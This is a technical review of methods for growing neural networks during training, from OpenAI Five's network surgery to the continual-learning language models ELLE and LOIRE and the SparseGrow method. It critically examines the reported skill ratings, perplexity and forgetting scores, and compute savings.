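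Doing all this by hand was laborious, and Raiman and colleagues automated part of it. Their method traces which parameters each input affects, compares the old network with the new one and identifies the weights that can be copied. When they added 12 new inputs per hero to the agent that had played OG, the method carried over 98.68% of the parameters. They left open how to continue training without disrupting the transferred weights.

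### Skill ratings across the surgeries

OpenAI measured the agent's progress with TrueSkill, a system that rates players by the results of their games. A rating of 0 corresponds to an agent that acts at random, and a hand-written script that can defeat beginners scores about 105. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of games. A separate group of machines kept downloading the latest version of the agent and playing it against reference agents of similar strength. They recorded a rating after 750 games, about once every two hours. There were 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The highest rated, at 254, was the version that beat OG.

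Berner and colleagues report that surgery allowed training to continue without loss of performance. The one irregularity they discuss is a bend in the skill curve after about 600 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). At that point the agent had just received control of buyback and the game had moved to version 7.20. They attribute part of the bend to rating every version of the agent in the final version of the game, which put agents trained under older rules at a disadvantage.

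The rest of the curve shows no dip at a surgery, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Berner and colleagues leave out of their list the surgeries that they reverted after training failed. They chose the size of the LSTM's new random weights by checking that the rating did not noticeably fall, so a dip at the largest expansion would have led them to pick smaller weights. They also slowed down the introduction of new actions when the rating dropped. The smooth curve shows that careful engineers can enlarge an agent without a visible loss of skill, but it is little evidence of how often an expansion would go wrong without their supervision. Restarts and reverts stretched 180 days of training over ten months, which hints that such failures may be common.

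OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that the version of the agent that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost to professional teams in August 2018. It attributed the improvement to training compute, of which the later version had received eight times as much. OpenAI had also doubled the LSTM three days after the August losses, but no run continued with the smaller LSTM, so the contribution of the extra parameters is unknown.

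### Rerun: the same agent from scratch

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. It had the final network, inputs and game rules from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | About 10 months | About 2 months |
| Compute for updating the network (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 by the match with OG | 150 ± 5 |
| LSTM units | 2,048, then 4,096 | 4,096 |
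| Batch size (time steps per update) | 1.0 to 3.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Lowest learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of the original compute and ended up much stronger than the original agent. Berner and colleagues stopped it while it was still improving, and they concluded that the original agent had plateaued at a weaker level than training from scratch could reach. Their main text gives 12 June 2019 as Rerun's end date, but an appendix gives 12 July, which fits the two-month duration they report.

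Surgery still saved time compared with restarting after every change, since twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months and the project took ten. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, because a team that had to restart each time would have made fewer changes. The original run used about as much compute as five Reruns, so surgery would have saved compute only if the team had otherwise needed more than about five full restarts. This estimate favors restarting, because Rerun benefited from settings that the team had discovered during the original run. If the final design had been known in advance, Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery.

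The compute figures also depend on what is counted. Both cover only the machines that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the total cost in dollars. Berner and colleagues also point out that if they had restarted the original run after five months, the usual way of counting would have ignored all the compute used before the restart. With surgery, that earlier compute is still counted.

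Rerun does not show that enlarging the network caused the plateau. OpenAI Five began with a smaller LSTM, trained for months under outdated rules, and went through many changes to its training settings, some of which the engineers later reversed. Before the August 2018 matches, they repeatedly changed the learning rate under time pressure. Rerun avoided all of this at once and was a single run, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of doubling the LSTM from the effects of habits learned under the old rules or poor settings. An experiment that isolated growth would have enlarged the network in a fixed game, with a fixed schedule, and compared it with a network that was large from the start.

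Changing the game gradually may have helped in one respect. When Rerun agents started with every item available, the Divine Rapier set off a feedback loop that lowered their skill. With the item banned, their rating kept rising. The original agent received the item late in training and did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect the difference came from how the heroes shared rewards at the time, because a Rapier drops when its owner dies and an enemy can pick it up.

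### What a tester could have learned from the ratings

The ratings would have given a safety tester a good chance of catching a badly damaged agent. This is an inference from the procedure, since Berner and colleagues did not study the ratings as a safety test. The learning rate stayed at zero for several hours after surgery and a new rating came about every two hours, so any large drop in that period would have come from the surgery or a change to the game rather than further training. The ratings could therefore have distinguished forgetting caused by growth from damage done by new data.

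A tester would have had much more trouble finding out which abilities had changed, because a rating combines everything that affects winning into one number. A loss with one hero could offset a gain with another. The ratings alone would not have shown that the agent's style of play shifted over the run from early group fights towards gathering resources when it was behind. They also would not have shown a loss of coverage. When version 7.20 substantially changed the hero Lich, OpenAI removed him from the agent's pool, and a rating doesn't measure an agent's skill with heroes it no longer plays.

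Small defects could also have gone unnoticed. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unmodified self. The parameters remained from an abandoned experiment because the surgery tools could not easily remove them. A 55% win rate corresponds to a little over one point on the TrueSkill scale, which is less than the difference of about two points between identical small-scale training runs.

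The reference pool was also limited because most of its members came from the same training run and could share the agent's weaknesses. Games against humans provided a partial check. In a four-day public event, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 29 teams found a way to beat it. Neither the ratings nor these games could have revealed how much stronger the same network could become. OpenAI Five was good enough to beat the world champions, and only Rerun showed that two months of training from scratch would produce an agent that beat it almost every time.

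### Language models enlarged in mid-training

OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters, and developers have since enlarged language models that are thousands of times larger. Published accounts of that work give figures for model size and training data more often than for the capabilities the models gained or lost.

*52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a large early case, Tele-FLM-1T, which grew from 52 billion parameters to 102 billion and then to just over 1 trillion. The team multiplied the contribution of each new part by a mask that started at 0, which preserved the model's function exactly, and raised the mask to 1 over a set number of steps. OpenAI had phased in buyback in much the same way, but by changing the share of games that included it, not the network. Each stage received less data than the one before, with 2,003 billion tokens at 52 billion parameters,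 300 billion at 102 billion, and 15.7 billion, or 0.7% of the total, at full size. The paper reports that the model recovered what it had learned earlier and that its loss fell faster after each expansion. The team lacked the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or run a full set of benchmarks on the largest one, so the benefits and drawbacks of the final tenfold expansion remain unmeasured.

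*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model of 560 billion parameters from Meituan's LongCat team. Each layer of such a model holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make 28 layers. The loss rose at first, because stacking changes the function the model computes, and then fell faster than it did when training started from random weights. But the team enlarged the model very early in a run of more than 20 trillion tokens, when it had little capability to lose, so the result is weak evidence about enlarging a mature model.

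*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarged mixture-of-experts models that had already converged, with up to 70 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The enlarged models scored about 10.6% higher in accuracy than models trained from scratch with the same additional compute. This seems to contradict Rerun, but the two comparisons treat earlier compute differently. *Beyond Sunk Costs* counts only the compute used after the expansion, which is sensible for a developer who already has the smaller model. The Rerun comparison counts all the compute used over OpenAI Five's entire history, which is the relevant figure for someone planning a project from the beginning.

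There may still be a limit to how well a heavily trained model can be reused, as the title of *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) states. In one of its experiments, with a model of 0.1 billion parameters, continuing at the original learning rate gave better final results than continuing at a lower one, both for further training on code and for stacking. By contrast, Li and colleagues started each stage of Tele-FLM's training at a learning rate close to the final rate of the previous stage. The results from the 0.1-billion-parameter model may not carry over to one with a trillion parameters, but they are a reason to suspect that OpenAI Five's very low learning rate late in training contributed to its plateau.

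*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what goes wrong when a model is enlarged, from a much smaller project. Shravan used a single machine with eight GPUs to grow a language model from 1.78 billion parameters to mixtures of experts with 5 billion, then 9 billion, and finally about 119 billion, of which 5.93 billion are active for any token. He writes that many laboratories grow their models but few publish how. In several of his failures, the enlarged model had a plausible loss even though the expansion had broken something the rest of training depended on. To show that the final model works, he reports its loss on held-out text in each domain, but no benchmark scores.

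## ELLE and LOIRE: language models enlarged for each new body of text

The large language models in the previous section grew mainly to save compute, and their developers had most of the training text from the start. Qin and colleagues enlarged language models because new text kept arriving. Their method, ELLE, enlarges the model before each new body of text, then trains it on the new text mixed with a little of the old. *LOIRE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this plan but replaces ELLE's approximate expansions with ones exact in theory, and uses earlier versions of the model to teach later ones.

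Both groups trained their models on five domains of text, one at a time: Wikipedia and books, news, Amazon reviews, biomedical papers, and computer science papers. The models were small by current standards. But the experiments also include fixed-size models trained on the same stream of text, a comparison that accounts of larger models usually lack, so we can ask how much of the benefit comes from growth.

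### How ELLE enlarges a model

ELLE widens a layer by copying units, much as Net2Net does. Suppose a layer computes y = xW, where x lists the outputs of the units below. Row i of the matrix W then holds the outgoing weights of unit i. For every new unit, the procedure picks an existing unit at random to copy. Let m(i) be the unit that row i comes from, with m(i) = i for the old units. The rows of the larger matrix are

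$$W'_i = \frac{1}{C_i}\,W_{m(i)} + \mathbb{1}(C_i>1)\,\delta_i,$$

where C<sub>i</sub> counts the rows that come from the same unit as row i, δ<sub>i</sub> is a row of small random numbers, and the factor 𝟙(C<sub>i</sub> > 1) is 1 if the unit has been copied and 0 if not.

For example, if two new units copy a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.9, then C is 3 and each of the three rows gets 0.3 plus noise. With noise of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.005, the three weights sum to 0.895, so the next layer receives almost the same signal as before. As in Net2Net, the noise lets the copies develop differently.

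A second inexactness comes from layer normalisation, a step in transformers that subtracts the mean of a list of values and divides by their standard deviation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, pointed out that copying some units and not others changes both statistics, which alters every value in the list. Copying every unit the same number of times avoids this but at least doubles the width each time. ELLE grows in smaller steps. When Han and colleagues reproduced it at a larger scale, they widened the model from 1,024 to 1,280, 1,536, 1,792 and 2,048.

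To add depth, ELLE copies selected layers and inserts each copy next to its original. A transformer layer adds a correction F(x) to its input x instead of replacing it, so the copy adds one more similar correction, which limits the change in the output. *Beyond Sunk Costs* reports that duplicated layers change the output little when normalisation comes before the correction, as in most recent models. When normalisation comes after the addition, as in BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, they cause a significant drop in performance right after expansion.

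Because neither kind of expansion is exact, ELLE then warms up the enlarged model by training it on stored samples of the old domains to recover what it lost. A test for forgetting caused by growth therefore has to come before the warm-up. After the warm-up, the model trains on the new domain, with nine parts of new text to one part of stored old text.

ELLE also gives each domain a prompt, a learned vector placed before the input during training. A developer who later fine-tunes the model on a biomedical task, for example, puts the biomedical prompt before the text to help the model use the relevant knowledge.

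### Forgetting more and predicting better

In Qin and colleagues' main experiment, each domain supplied about 3,400 million tokens, and the model grew from about 30 million to 125 million parameters. Every method had the same wall-clock training time, so methods that needed more computation per step took fewer steps. One competing method was a progressive network, which adds a column for each domain and freezes the earlier ones. After the fifth domain, the results for GPT-style models, which predict the next token, were as follows.

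| Method | Average perplexity (AP) | Average rise on earlier domains (AP⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 60.64 | 80.48 |
| Progressive network | 21.43 | 0.00 |
| ELLE | 20.49 | 4.31 |

ELLE forgot more than the progressive network but still predicted text better on average. This is possible because AP⁺ compares each model only with its own earlier scores. Suppose the progressive network reaches a perplexity of 24 on news and stays there, while ELLE reaches 19 and later rises to 23.3. ELLE has forgotten 4.3 points but still predicts news better.

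The time limit is one likely reason for the stronger start. A progressive network has to run all its frozen columns to train the newest one, so it fits fewer steps into the same hours. Its frozen columns also cannot learn from later text, as shared weights can.

The margin is small and depends on how many domains the models have been trained on. After the fourth domain, the progressive network was ahead, with an average perplexity of 22.19 against 22.29. Both methods do far better than no protection, and a developer who cares about stable behaviour might reasonably accept perplexity a point higher to have columns that never change. But again, forgetting is zero only if the right column is picked, and a news story about a drug trial could belong to either of two columns.

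### LOIRE grows one dimension at a time

ELLE enlarges several dimensions of the model a little at each stage, while LOIRE enlarges only one. LOIRE's GPT-style model grew from 27.59 million parameters to 104.78 million in four steps. Han and colleagues doubled the hidden size (the length of the vector that represents each token) from 384 to 768 before the second domain, the feed-forward layers from 1,024 units to 2,048 before the third, the attention heads from 6 to 12 before the fourth, and the number of layers from 6 to 12 before the fifth.

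Han and colleagues took the order of expansion from Yao and colleagues, who found that a larger hidden size helps early, while extra layers should come late because they slow every training step for limited gain. When Han and colleagues reversed most of the order, adding layers first and increasing hidden size last, the final average perplexity rose from 19.19 to 22.23. But the reversed schedule also kept the model smaller for longer. Its dimensions imply about 45 million parameters just before the last expansion, compared with about 72 million in the original order, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the order and how much from the smaller size.

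*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) provided the rules for three of the four expansions. As in OpenAI's surgery, each new part, such as an attention head, starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. When the hidden size grows, every token's vector gets extra entries set to zero, and every component that writes to them initially writes zero.

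For depth, LOIRE copies a layer, places the copy directly after the original, and controls it with a gate λ:

$$H_{\text{out}} = \lambda H + (1-\lambda)\,\text{Layer}(H).$$

Here H is the input to the copied layer. When λ = 1, the output equals the input, so the model skips the copy. λ then falls to 0 over 5,000 training steps, after which the copy works as an ordinary layer. Yao and colleagues had already used the same formula with a mask in place of 1 − λ, and Tele-FLM used masks of this kind to grow. LOIRE's contribution is therefore mostly the choice of where to put the copy.

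After each expansion LOIRE also goes through a warm-up, with one addition to ELLE's, which is distillation. In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the predictions of another model, its teacher. LOIRE's teachers are all its own earlier versions, one saved at the end of each domain. At stage t the model minimises

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \sum_{j<t}\beta_j\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_j \,\|\, P_t\right).$$

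L<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. P<sub>j</sub> is the set of probabilities that version j gives to possible next tokens, and P<sub>t</sub> is the set from the current model. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they differ more. The weights β started at 0.1 and were zero after 1,000 steps, so the earlier versions affected only the first part of the warm-up.

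### An exact expansion that changed perplexity

Few researchers check whether an exact expansion is exact in practice. Han and colleagues did, by measuring perplexity just before and just after each expansion of a BERT-style version. They trained it only on English Wikipedia, so that no change of domain could affect the result.

| Expansion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 6.72 | 7.48 | +0.76 (11%) |
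| Feed-forward layers | 5.68 | 5.90 | +0.22 (4%) |
| Attention heads | 4.98 | 5.18 | +0.20 (4%) |
| Layers | 4.70 | 4.79 | +0.09 (2%) |

In theory every change should be zero. Han and colleagues acknowledge the deviations and leave the cause to future work. Yao and colleagues' argument about layer normalisation is a good candidate explanation for the largest one. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 3). Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so layer normalisation turns it into (−1, 1). If the hidden size doubles and the new entries are zero, the vector becomes (1, 3, 0, 0), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. Layer normalisation now gives about (0, 1.63, −0.82, −0.82), so the old entries have changed and the new ones are no longer zero.

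Gesmundo and Maile avoid this problem because their proof assumes RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and does not subtract the mean. The root mean square is √5 for (1, 3) and √2.5 for (1, 3, 0, 0), so the old entries come out larger by a factor of √2. They cancel this by shrinking the learned scaling values by the same factor. The equations in *LOIRE* use layer normalisation, and the proof assumes that normalising the longer vector gives the old result followed by zeros, which the example shows to be false. Yao and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the new entries out of the mean and standard deviation until training has phased them in.

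This explanation does not cover the other three expansions, which do not change the length of the normalised vector. Six new heads built by LOIRE's rule would add at least 7 million parameters, yet Han and colleagues list 71.69 million both before and after adding the heads, and they say that the number of heads does not affect a model's size. That is true if the existing weights are divided among more heads, but dividing them changes what the model computes. A gate at 1 skips the added layers completely, so even a change of 0.09 suggests some difference in the implementation or the measurement that the equations do not include.

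Yao and colleagues tested how much exactness matters by removing their masks and letting new parts with random weights act at once. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, a large BERT model grown with masks averaged 83.2. One grown without them averaged 82.2, the same as a model trained at full size from the start. With several expansions in a short period, the scores were 79.1 and 77.9. A loss of about one point is modest, but all the training text stayed available in these runs, so the model could relearn whatever the expansion had damaged. A model that keeps only a tenth of an old domain has less to relearn from. An 11% rise in perplexity at the moment of expansion is also reason enough to test the enlarged model rather than rely on the proof.

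### The five-stage comparison

For the main comparison, Han and colleagues took 10 GB of text from each domain, set aside a tenth for replay and trained for 20,000 steps per stage. The first table gives the average perplexity at the end of each stage. The first four models have a fixed size, either the 27.59 million parameters that LOIRE started with or the 104.78 million it ended with.

| Average perplexity (AP) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
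|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (GPT_S) | 38.69 | 48.83 | 82.15 | 82.30 | 59.59 |
| Small with replay (ER) | 38.69 | 42.28 | 45.30 | 40.24 | 35.94 |
| Large (GPT_L) | 22.43 | 27.69 | 48.87 | 47.75 | 36.01 |
| Large with replay (GPT_R) | 22.43 | 23.78 | 25.92 | 22.61 | 20.66 |
| ELLE | 38.69 | 34.33 | 31.72 | 25.60 | 21.75 |
| LOIRE, no distillation | 38.69 | 33.83 | 33.46 | 29.95 | 22.85 |
| LOIRE, one teacher | 38.69 | 32.81 | 32.50 | 29.41 | 22.19 |
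| LOIRE | 38.69 | 31.72 | 29.18 | 24.63 | 19.19 |

The scores for forgetting begin at stage 2, because no earlier domain exists before then.

| Average rise on earlier domains (AP⁺) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (GPT_S) | 23.44 | 96.61 | 117.04 | 83.25 |
| Small with replay (ER) | 9.87 | 14.45 | 21.67 | 19.22 |
| Large (GPT_L) | 12.86 | 55.50 | 64.30 | 48.88 |
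| Large with replay (GPT_R) | 3.42 | 6.37 | 9.14 | 8.58 |
| ELLE | −0.79 | 1.21 | 4.30 | 3.13 |
| LOIRE, no distillation | −1.37 | 3.78 | 11.34 | 5.35 |
| LOIRE, one teacher | −2.67 | 3.02 | 11.07 | 4.86 |
| LOIRE | −5.32 | −2.68 | −0.94 | −3.84 |

LOIRE finished with the lowest average perplexity and the lowest AP⁺. ELLE's scores differ from those Qin and colleagues reported because Han and colleagues reran the method with their own data and settings.

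LOIRE's negative AP⁺ means that its perplexity on earlier domains fell on average after it trained on later ones. The scores for each domain support a less favorable explanation for this drop than the reverse of forgetting.

| Perplexity of LOIRE after | Wikipedia and books | News | Reviews | Biomedical | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 38.69 | – | – | – | – |
| Stage 2 | 33.37 | 30.16 | – | – | – |
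| Stage 3 | 32.03 | 31.45 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Stage 4 | 33.01 | 30.55 | 27.13 | 13.45 | – |
| Stage 5 | 28.71 | 27.60 | 24.27 | 11.03 | 12.28 |

Over the whole run, perplexity on the four earlier domains fell by 9.98, 2.56, 0.40 and 2.42 points. Almost two thirds of the total comes from Wikipedia and books, which the model learned when it was smallest and had seen the least text. It had the most room to improve there, and it improved through replay as it grew. Even so, its perplexity on this domain ended at 28.71, while the large fixed model had reached 22.43 after its first stage. A model can get a better AP⁺ by starting with high perplexity, which gives growing models an advantage because they start small.

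The average also obscures losses in individual domains. At the end of stage 4, AP⁺ was −0.94, which suggests no forgetting, but perplexity on reviews had risen by 10% since the model finished training on that domain.

### Separating growth from replay and distillation

LOIRE combines growth, replay and distillation, and the five-stage results roughly separate their effects. Size helps by itself, since without replay the large fixed model ended at 36.01 and the small one at 59.59. Replay helps about as much, bringing the small model down to 35.94 and the large one to 20.66. Replay protects against forgetting much more than size does, cutting the large model's AP⁺ from 48.88 to 8.58.

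Growth with replay but no distillation reached 22.85, slightly worse than the large model with replay, which was full size from the beginning. The grown model's AP⁺ was lower, at 5.35 against 8.58, but it had the easier starting point. On this evidence, growing the model did not make it better than a large fixed model with the same access to old data.

Distillation put LOIRE ahead, but apparently only when it used all the earlier versions as teachers. With a single teacher, the average perplexity was 22.19, hardly better than with none. A plausible reason is that the latest version has already forgotten some of what it learned from the early domains, whereas each older version still has the domain it had just learned. Distillation does not guarantee an improvement. A small model of fixed size that learned from its predecessor through another method, Token-KD, ended at 56.77, close to the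 result with no protection against forgetting.

LOIRE does not report results for a large fixed model trained with both replay and several teachers. Distillation does not require growth, since a fixed model could learn from saved copies of itself in the same way. Until someone runs that comparison, distillation is a better explanation than growth for LOIRE's lead of 1.47 points over the large model with replay.

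The results also hint at how large the noise is. At stage 2 only one earlier version of the model exists, so LOIRE with one teacher and LOIRE with all its teachers should be the same method, but their average perplexities differ by 1.09 points and their AP⁺ scores by 2.65. Either the two setups differ in a way the paper doesn't describe, or repeated runs can vary by about as much as the final gap between LOIRE and the best fixed-size model.

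The comparison also depends on when the models are evaluated. The large fixed model with replay had a lower average perplexity than LOIRE at each of the first four stages, by almost eight points at the second. A developer who released a model after every new domain would have given users a worse model in four of the five releases by growing it instead of using the large fixed model.

### Where the copies go, and what fine-tuning brings back

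Han and colleagues tested their placement of new layers by stacking the copies on top of the model in the last expansion and keeping everything else the same. Average perplexity rose from 19.19 to 62.64, and AP⁺ from −3.84 to 157.39. In a stacked model, the copy of an early layer receives the output of the last layer, which is very different from the input it learned to process. If they kept the gate, as their description suggests, the stacked model computed the same function as the old model at the moment of expansion, and its performance worsened later as the gate opened. In that case, preserving the function at expansion did not guarantee good performance after further training.

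They also fine-tuned each final model on ten classification tasks, two per domain, where the models differed much less than in perplexity. Despite its very high perplexity, the stacked model averaged about 82.9% accuracy, against 84.84% for LOIRE. In the main comparison, the small unprotected model reached 81.61%, the large one 82.74%, the large one with replay 83.18% and ELLE 83.35%. A 40-point gap in average perplexity between LOIRE and the small unprotected model corresponds to about three points of accuracy after fine-tuning.

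These tasks may depend little on the knowledge the models lost, or fine-tuning may have restored knowledge that was only hidden. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because they include no test of the same skills before fine-tuning. They also include no test of whether refusals or other trained behaviour survive an expansion.

### What the 29.22% is a saving on

Han and colleagues report that LOIRE used an average of 29.22% less computation than the large model with replay, which trains at its full 104.78 million parameters on every domain. LOIRE used 19% as much computation as that model in the first stage, 71% in the second, and 77% in the third and fourth. Compared with the large model without replay, LOIRE used an average of 23.8% less computation.

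The list omits the fifth stage, but the averages imply a figure of 110% for it. That figure fits the comparison with the model without replay, where LOIRE uses about a tenth more compute because of its stored text. In every other stage, LOIRE's compute relative to the model with replay is exactly 0.9 times its compute relative to the one without. Applying the same factor to the fifth stage would raise the 29.22% to about 31%, so the mistake, if it is one, understates LOIRE's advantage.

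The saving comes from the period when the model is small, above all the first domain, and it ends when the model reaches full size, so developers should not expect to save 29% on domains added later. Little of the saving comes from LOIRE's particular operators. In a larger version of the experiment, LOIRE averaged 21.48 × 10¹⁸ operations per stage and ELLE 21.56 × 10¹⁸, compared with 34.07 × 10¹⁸ for a fixed model. These counts seem to omit the operations used to run the teachers, since LOIRE's last stage uses almost the same number as ELLE's, which has no teachers. The omitted number is probably small because distillation stops after 1,000 steps.

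The comparison does not include a large model retrained on all five domains mixed together, the compute-heavy approach that ELLE and LOIRE are meant to replace. The figures therefore do not show how close either method comes to the quality of full retraining, or how much computation it saves.

### The billion-parameter run

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment at a larger scale. They trained a model of 177 million parameters on general web text, then grew it over the five domains to 1.11 billion. They compared it with a model that had 1.11 billion parameters from the start. The table gives AP and AP⁺ for both models after each stage.

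| Stage | LOIRE's parameters (millions) | AP, fixed model | AP, LOIRE | AP⁺, fixed model | AP⁺, LOIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.06 | 16.76 | – | – |
| 2 | 456 | 18.06 | 21.68 | 9.73 | 12.93 |
| 3 | 607 | 27.74 | 33.33 | 21.50 | 32.62 |
| 4 | 607 | 34.70 | 30.59 | 57.38 | 36.97 |
| 5 | 1,110 | 20.51 | 14.29 | 19.52 | 3.49 |

At stage 3, the grown model had forgotten more than the fixed one (an AP⁺ of 32.62 against 21.50) and had a higher average perplexity. By the end, it had forgotten far less (3.49 against 19.52), and its average perplexity was 6.22 points below the fixed model's 20.51. Han and colleagues report this difference as "about 6.22%", but it is a 30% reduction.

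Size may explain part of the reversal, since LOIRE had little more than half the fixed model's parameters at stage 3 and the same number by the last stage. Replay and distillation probably explain more of it. The fixed model seems to have trained without replay, because LOIRE's final stage used 10% more computation at the same size. In the smaller experiment, adding replay to a large fixed model lowered AP⁺ by 40 points, so replay alone could produce a 16-point gap.

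The fixed model also changed in an odd way. AP⁺ averages over three earlier domains at stage 4 and four at stage 5, so the total rise is about 172 points at stage 4 and 78 at stage 5. The model apparently regained much of what it had lost on Wikipedia, news or reviews while it trained on computer science papers. This may be because computer science papers are closer to ordinary English than biomedical ones. The pattern also resembles the return of hidden knowledge that Palit and colleagues saw in experiments with invented biographies. In either case, a test after the biomedical stage would have underestimated what the model could do one stage later.

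Making a model larger does not seem to prevent forgetting, the problem that ELLE and LOIRE address. After training on the second domain, perplexity on the first had risen by 61% in the small unprotected model, 57% in the large one and 69% in the fixed model with 1.11 billion parameters. *TFGN* (2026) reports a similar increase for a baseline with 8 billion parameters, whose perplexity on prose rose by 52%, from 33.23 to 50.41, after training on Python code. The texts differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they show no clear decline as model size increases almost 300-fold.

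## SparseGrow: forgetting caused by the expansion itself

LOIRE's perplexity rose by 2% to 11% at each expansion, before any training on new text. Zhao, Saxena and colleagues (2024) named this kind of loss growth-induced forgetting in *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* and proposed a method, SparseGrow, to limit it. They worked with small image classifiers, so growing the same network in several ways and comparing the forgetting took little compute.

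Growth-induced forgetting happens when a model uses its new parameters on old tasks. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it can occur without new data or any change to the old weights. A progressive network avoids it by using only the columns that existed when it learned a task, but it needs a task label to choose them. Zhao and colleagues studied the task-agnostic case, in which the model gets no label and every input passes through the whole enlarged model. A chatbot that uses all its layers for every prompt also works this way.

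### Three ways to disturb an old answer

In the two-weight network, the disturbance depends on where the new parameters go. After training on the old task, both weights are 1, and the network correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose a developer now adds parameters with random values.

- **Layer expansion** widens an existing layer. A new unit with incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.2 outputs 0.3. With an outgoing weight of 0.4 it adds 0.12, so the answer becomes 2.12.
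- **A lateral connection** adds a whole layer beside the old one and sums their outputs. If its weights are 0.8 and −0.1, it adds 0.7, and the answer becomes 2.7.
- **In-depth growth** inserts a layer that the old signal has to pass through. If its weight is −0.3, the answer becomes −0.6.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern is general. A few extra units add a small error to an otherwise intact signal, a lateral layer can add an error as large as the signal, and a random layer in the path replaces the signal.

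Widening a layer with random starting values only approximately preserves what the model does. Zhao and colleagues write that layer expansion has no effect on the model's behaviour, but they warn elsewhere that random initialisation can disrupt its answers.

### The comparison on scrambled digits

They tested the three ways of growing on permuted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are scrambled in a different fixed pattern for each domain. The network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which had about 11 million parameters in this experiment. It learned four domains in turn, with no stored examples and no method for reducing forgetting.

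Their measure of forgetting is backward transfer. If R<sub>i,i</sub> is the accuracy on domain i just after the model has learned it, and R<sub>T,i</sub> is the accuracy after the last of T domains, then

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right).$$

Backward transfer works like AP⁺ with the sign reversed, so a value of −0.4 means that accuracy on earlier domains fell by 40 percentage points on average.

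| Way of growing | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Implied accuracy on the three earlier domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 11.17 | 66.6% | −0.424 | 56% |
| Layer expansion | 11.31 | 67.9% | −0.406 | 58% |
| Lateral connections | 22.16 | 42.4% | −0.747 | 24% |
| In-depth growth | 19.93 | 37.3% | −0.814 | 17% |

The last column follows from the other figures, which imply that all four networks reached about 98% accuracy on each domain right after learning it. The networks therefore learned new domains about equally well and differed only in how much they kept. The deepened network's final accuracy on its earlier domains was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

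The gap is large, but the experiment does not show that widening is a safer kind of growth. Layer expansion added 1.2% to the parameters, while lateral connections added 98% and in-depth growth 78%, because both had to duplicate whole layers. Layer expansion may have done less damage simply because it added fewer random parameters. All three methods also started from random values, although two of them could have started without changing the network's answers. In-depth growth could have used Net2Net's identity layers, and lateral layers could have started at zero, so that they added nothing to the sum.

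Like AP⁺, backward transfer combines the two kinds of forgetting. Subtracting the no-growth result gives a rough estimate of the extra loss from growth, about 32 points for lateral connections and 39 for in-depth growth. Part of that loss may have come from how the enlarged network responded to new data rather than from the expansion itself.

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Continual Learning for Neural Network-Based Models* (2025), which contains a later account of the method, repeats this table and adds a longer sequence of 12 domains. After four domains, the network with lateral connections averaged 42.4% in the table but 67.2% in the longer sequence, and the deepened network averaged 37.3% and 57.7%. The network that did not grow scored 66.6% in both. In the longer sequence, lateral connections therefore did no harm after four domains, although they had lowered accuracy by about 10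 points after two. Zhao does not explain the difference between the table and the longer sequence. The lateral network's two reported scores after 12 domains cannot both be right, because together they imply an accuracy of at least 107% just after learning each domain.

Every run used a single fixed random seed, so there is no estimate of how much results vary by chance. In-depth growth's last place is fairly secure, since it came last at every stage of both experiments. Layer expansion's lead over no growth, 1.3 points after four domains and 0.8 after twelve, could be due to chance.

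### How SparseGrow works

SparseGrow starts from layer expansion and limits the forgetting this causes in two ways. Many of the new parameters end up at exactly zero, so they cannot affect old answers, and the method blocks updates to the weights that matter for old data.

The zeros come from pruning during training. Each output unit i has a threshold t<sub>i</sub>, and the network uses a weight W<sub>ij</sub> only if its absolute value exceeds that threshold. The thresholds are trained along with the weights, on the loss

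$$L(D;W) + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{i} e^{-t_i^{(l)}},$$

where L(D; W) is the ordinary error on the current data and l runs over the layers. The second term shrinks as thresholds rise, so training pushes them up and removes weights until the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. The constant α sets the balance.

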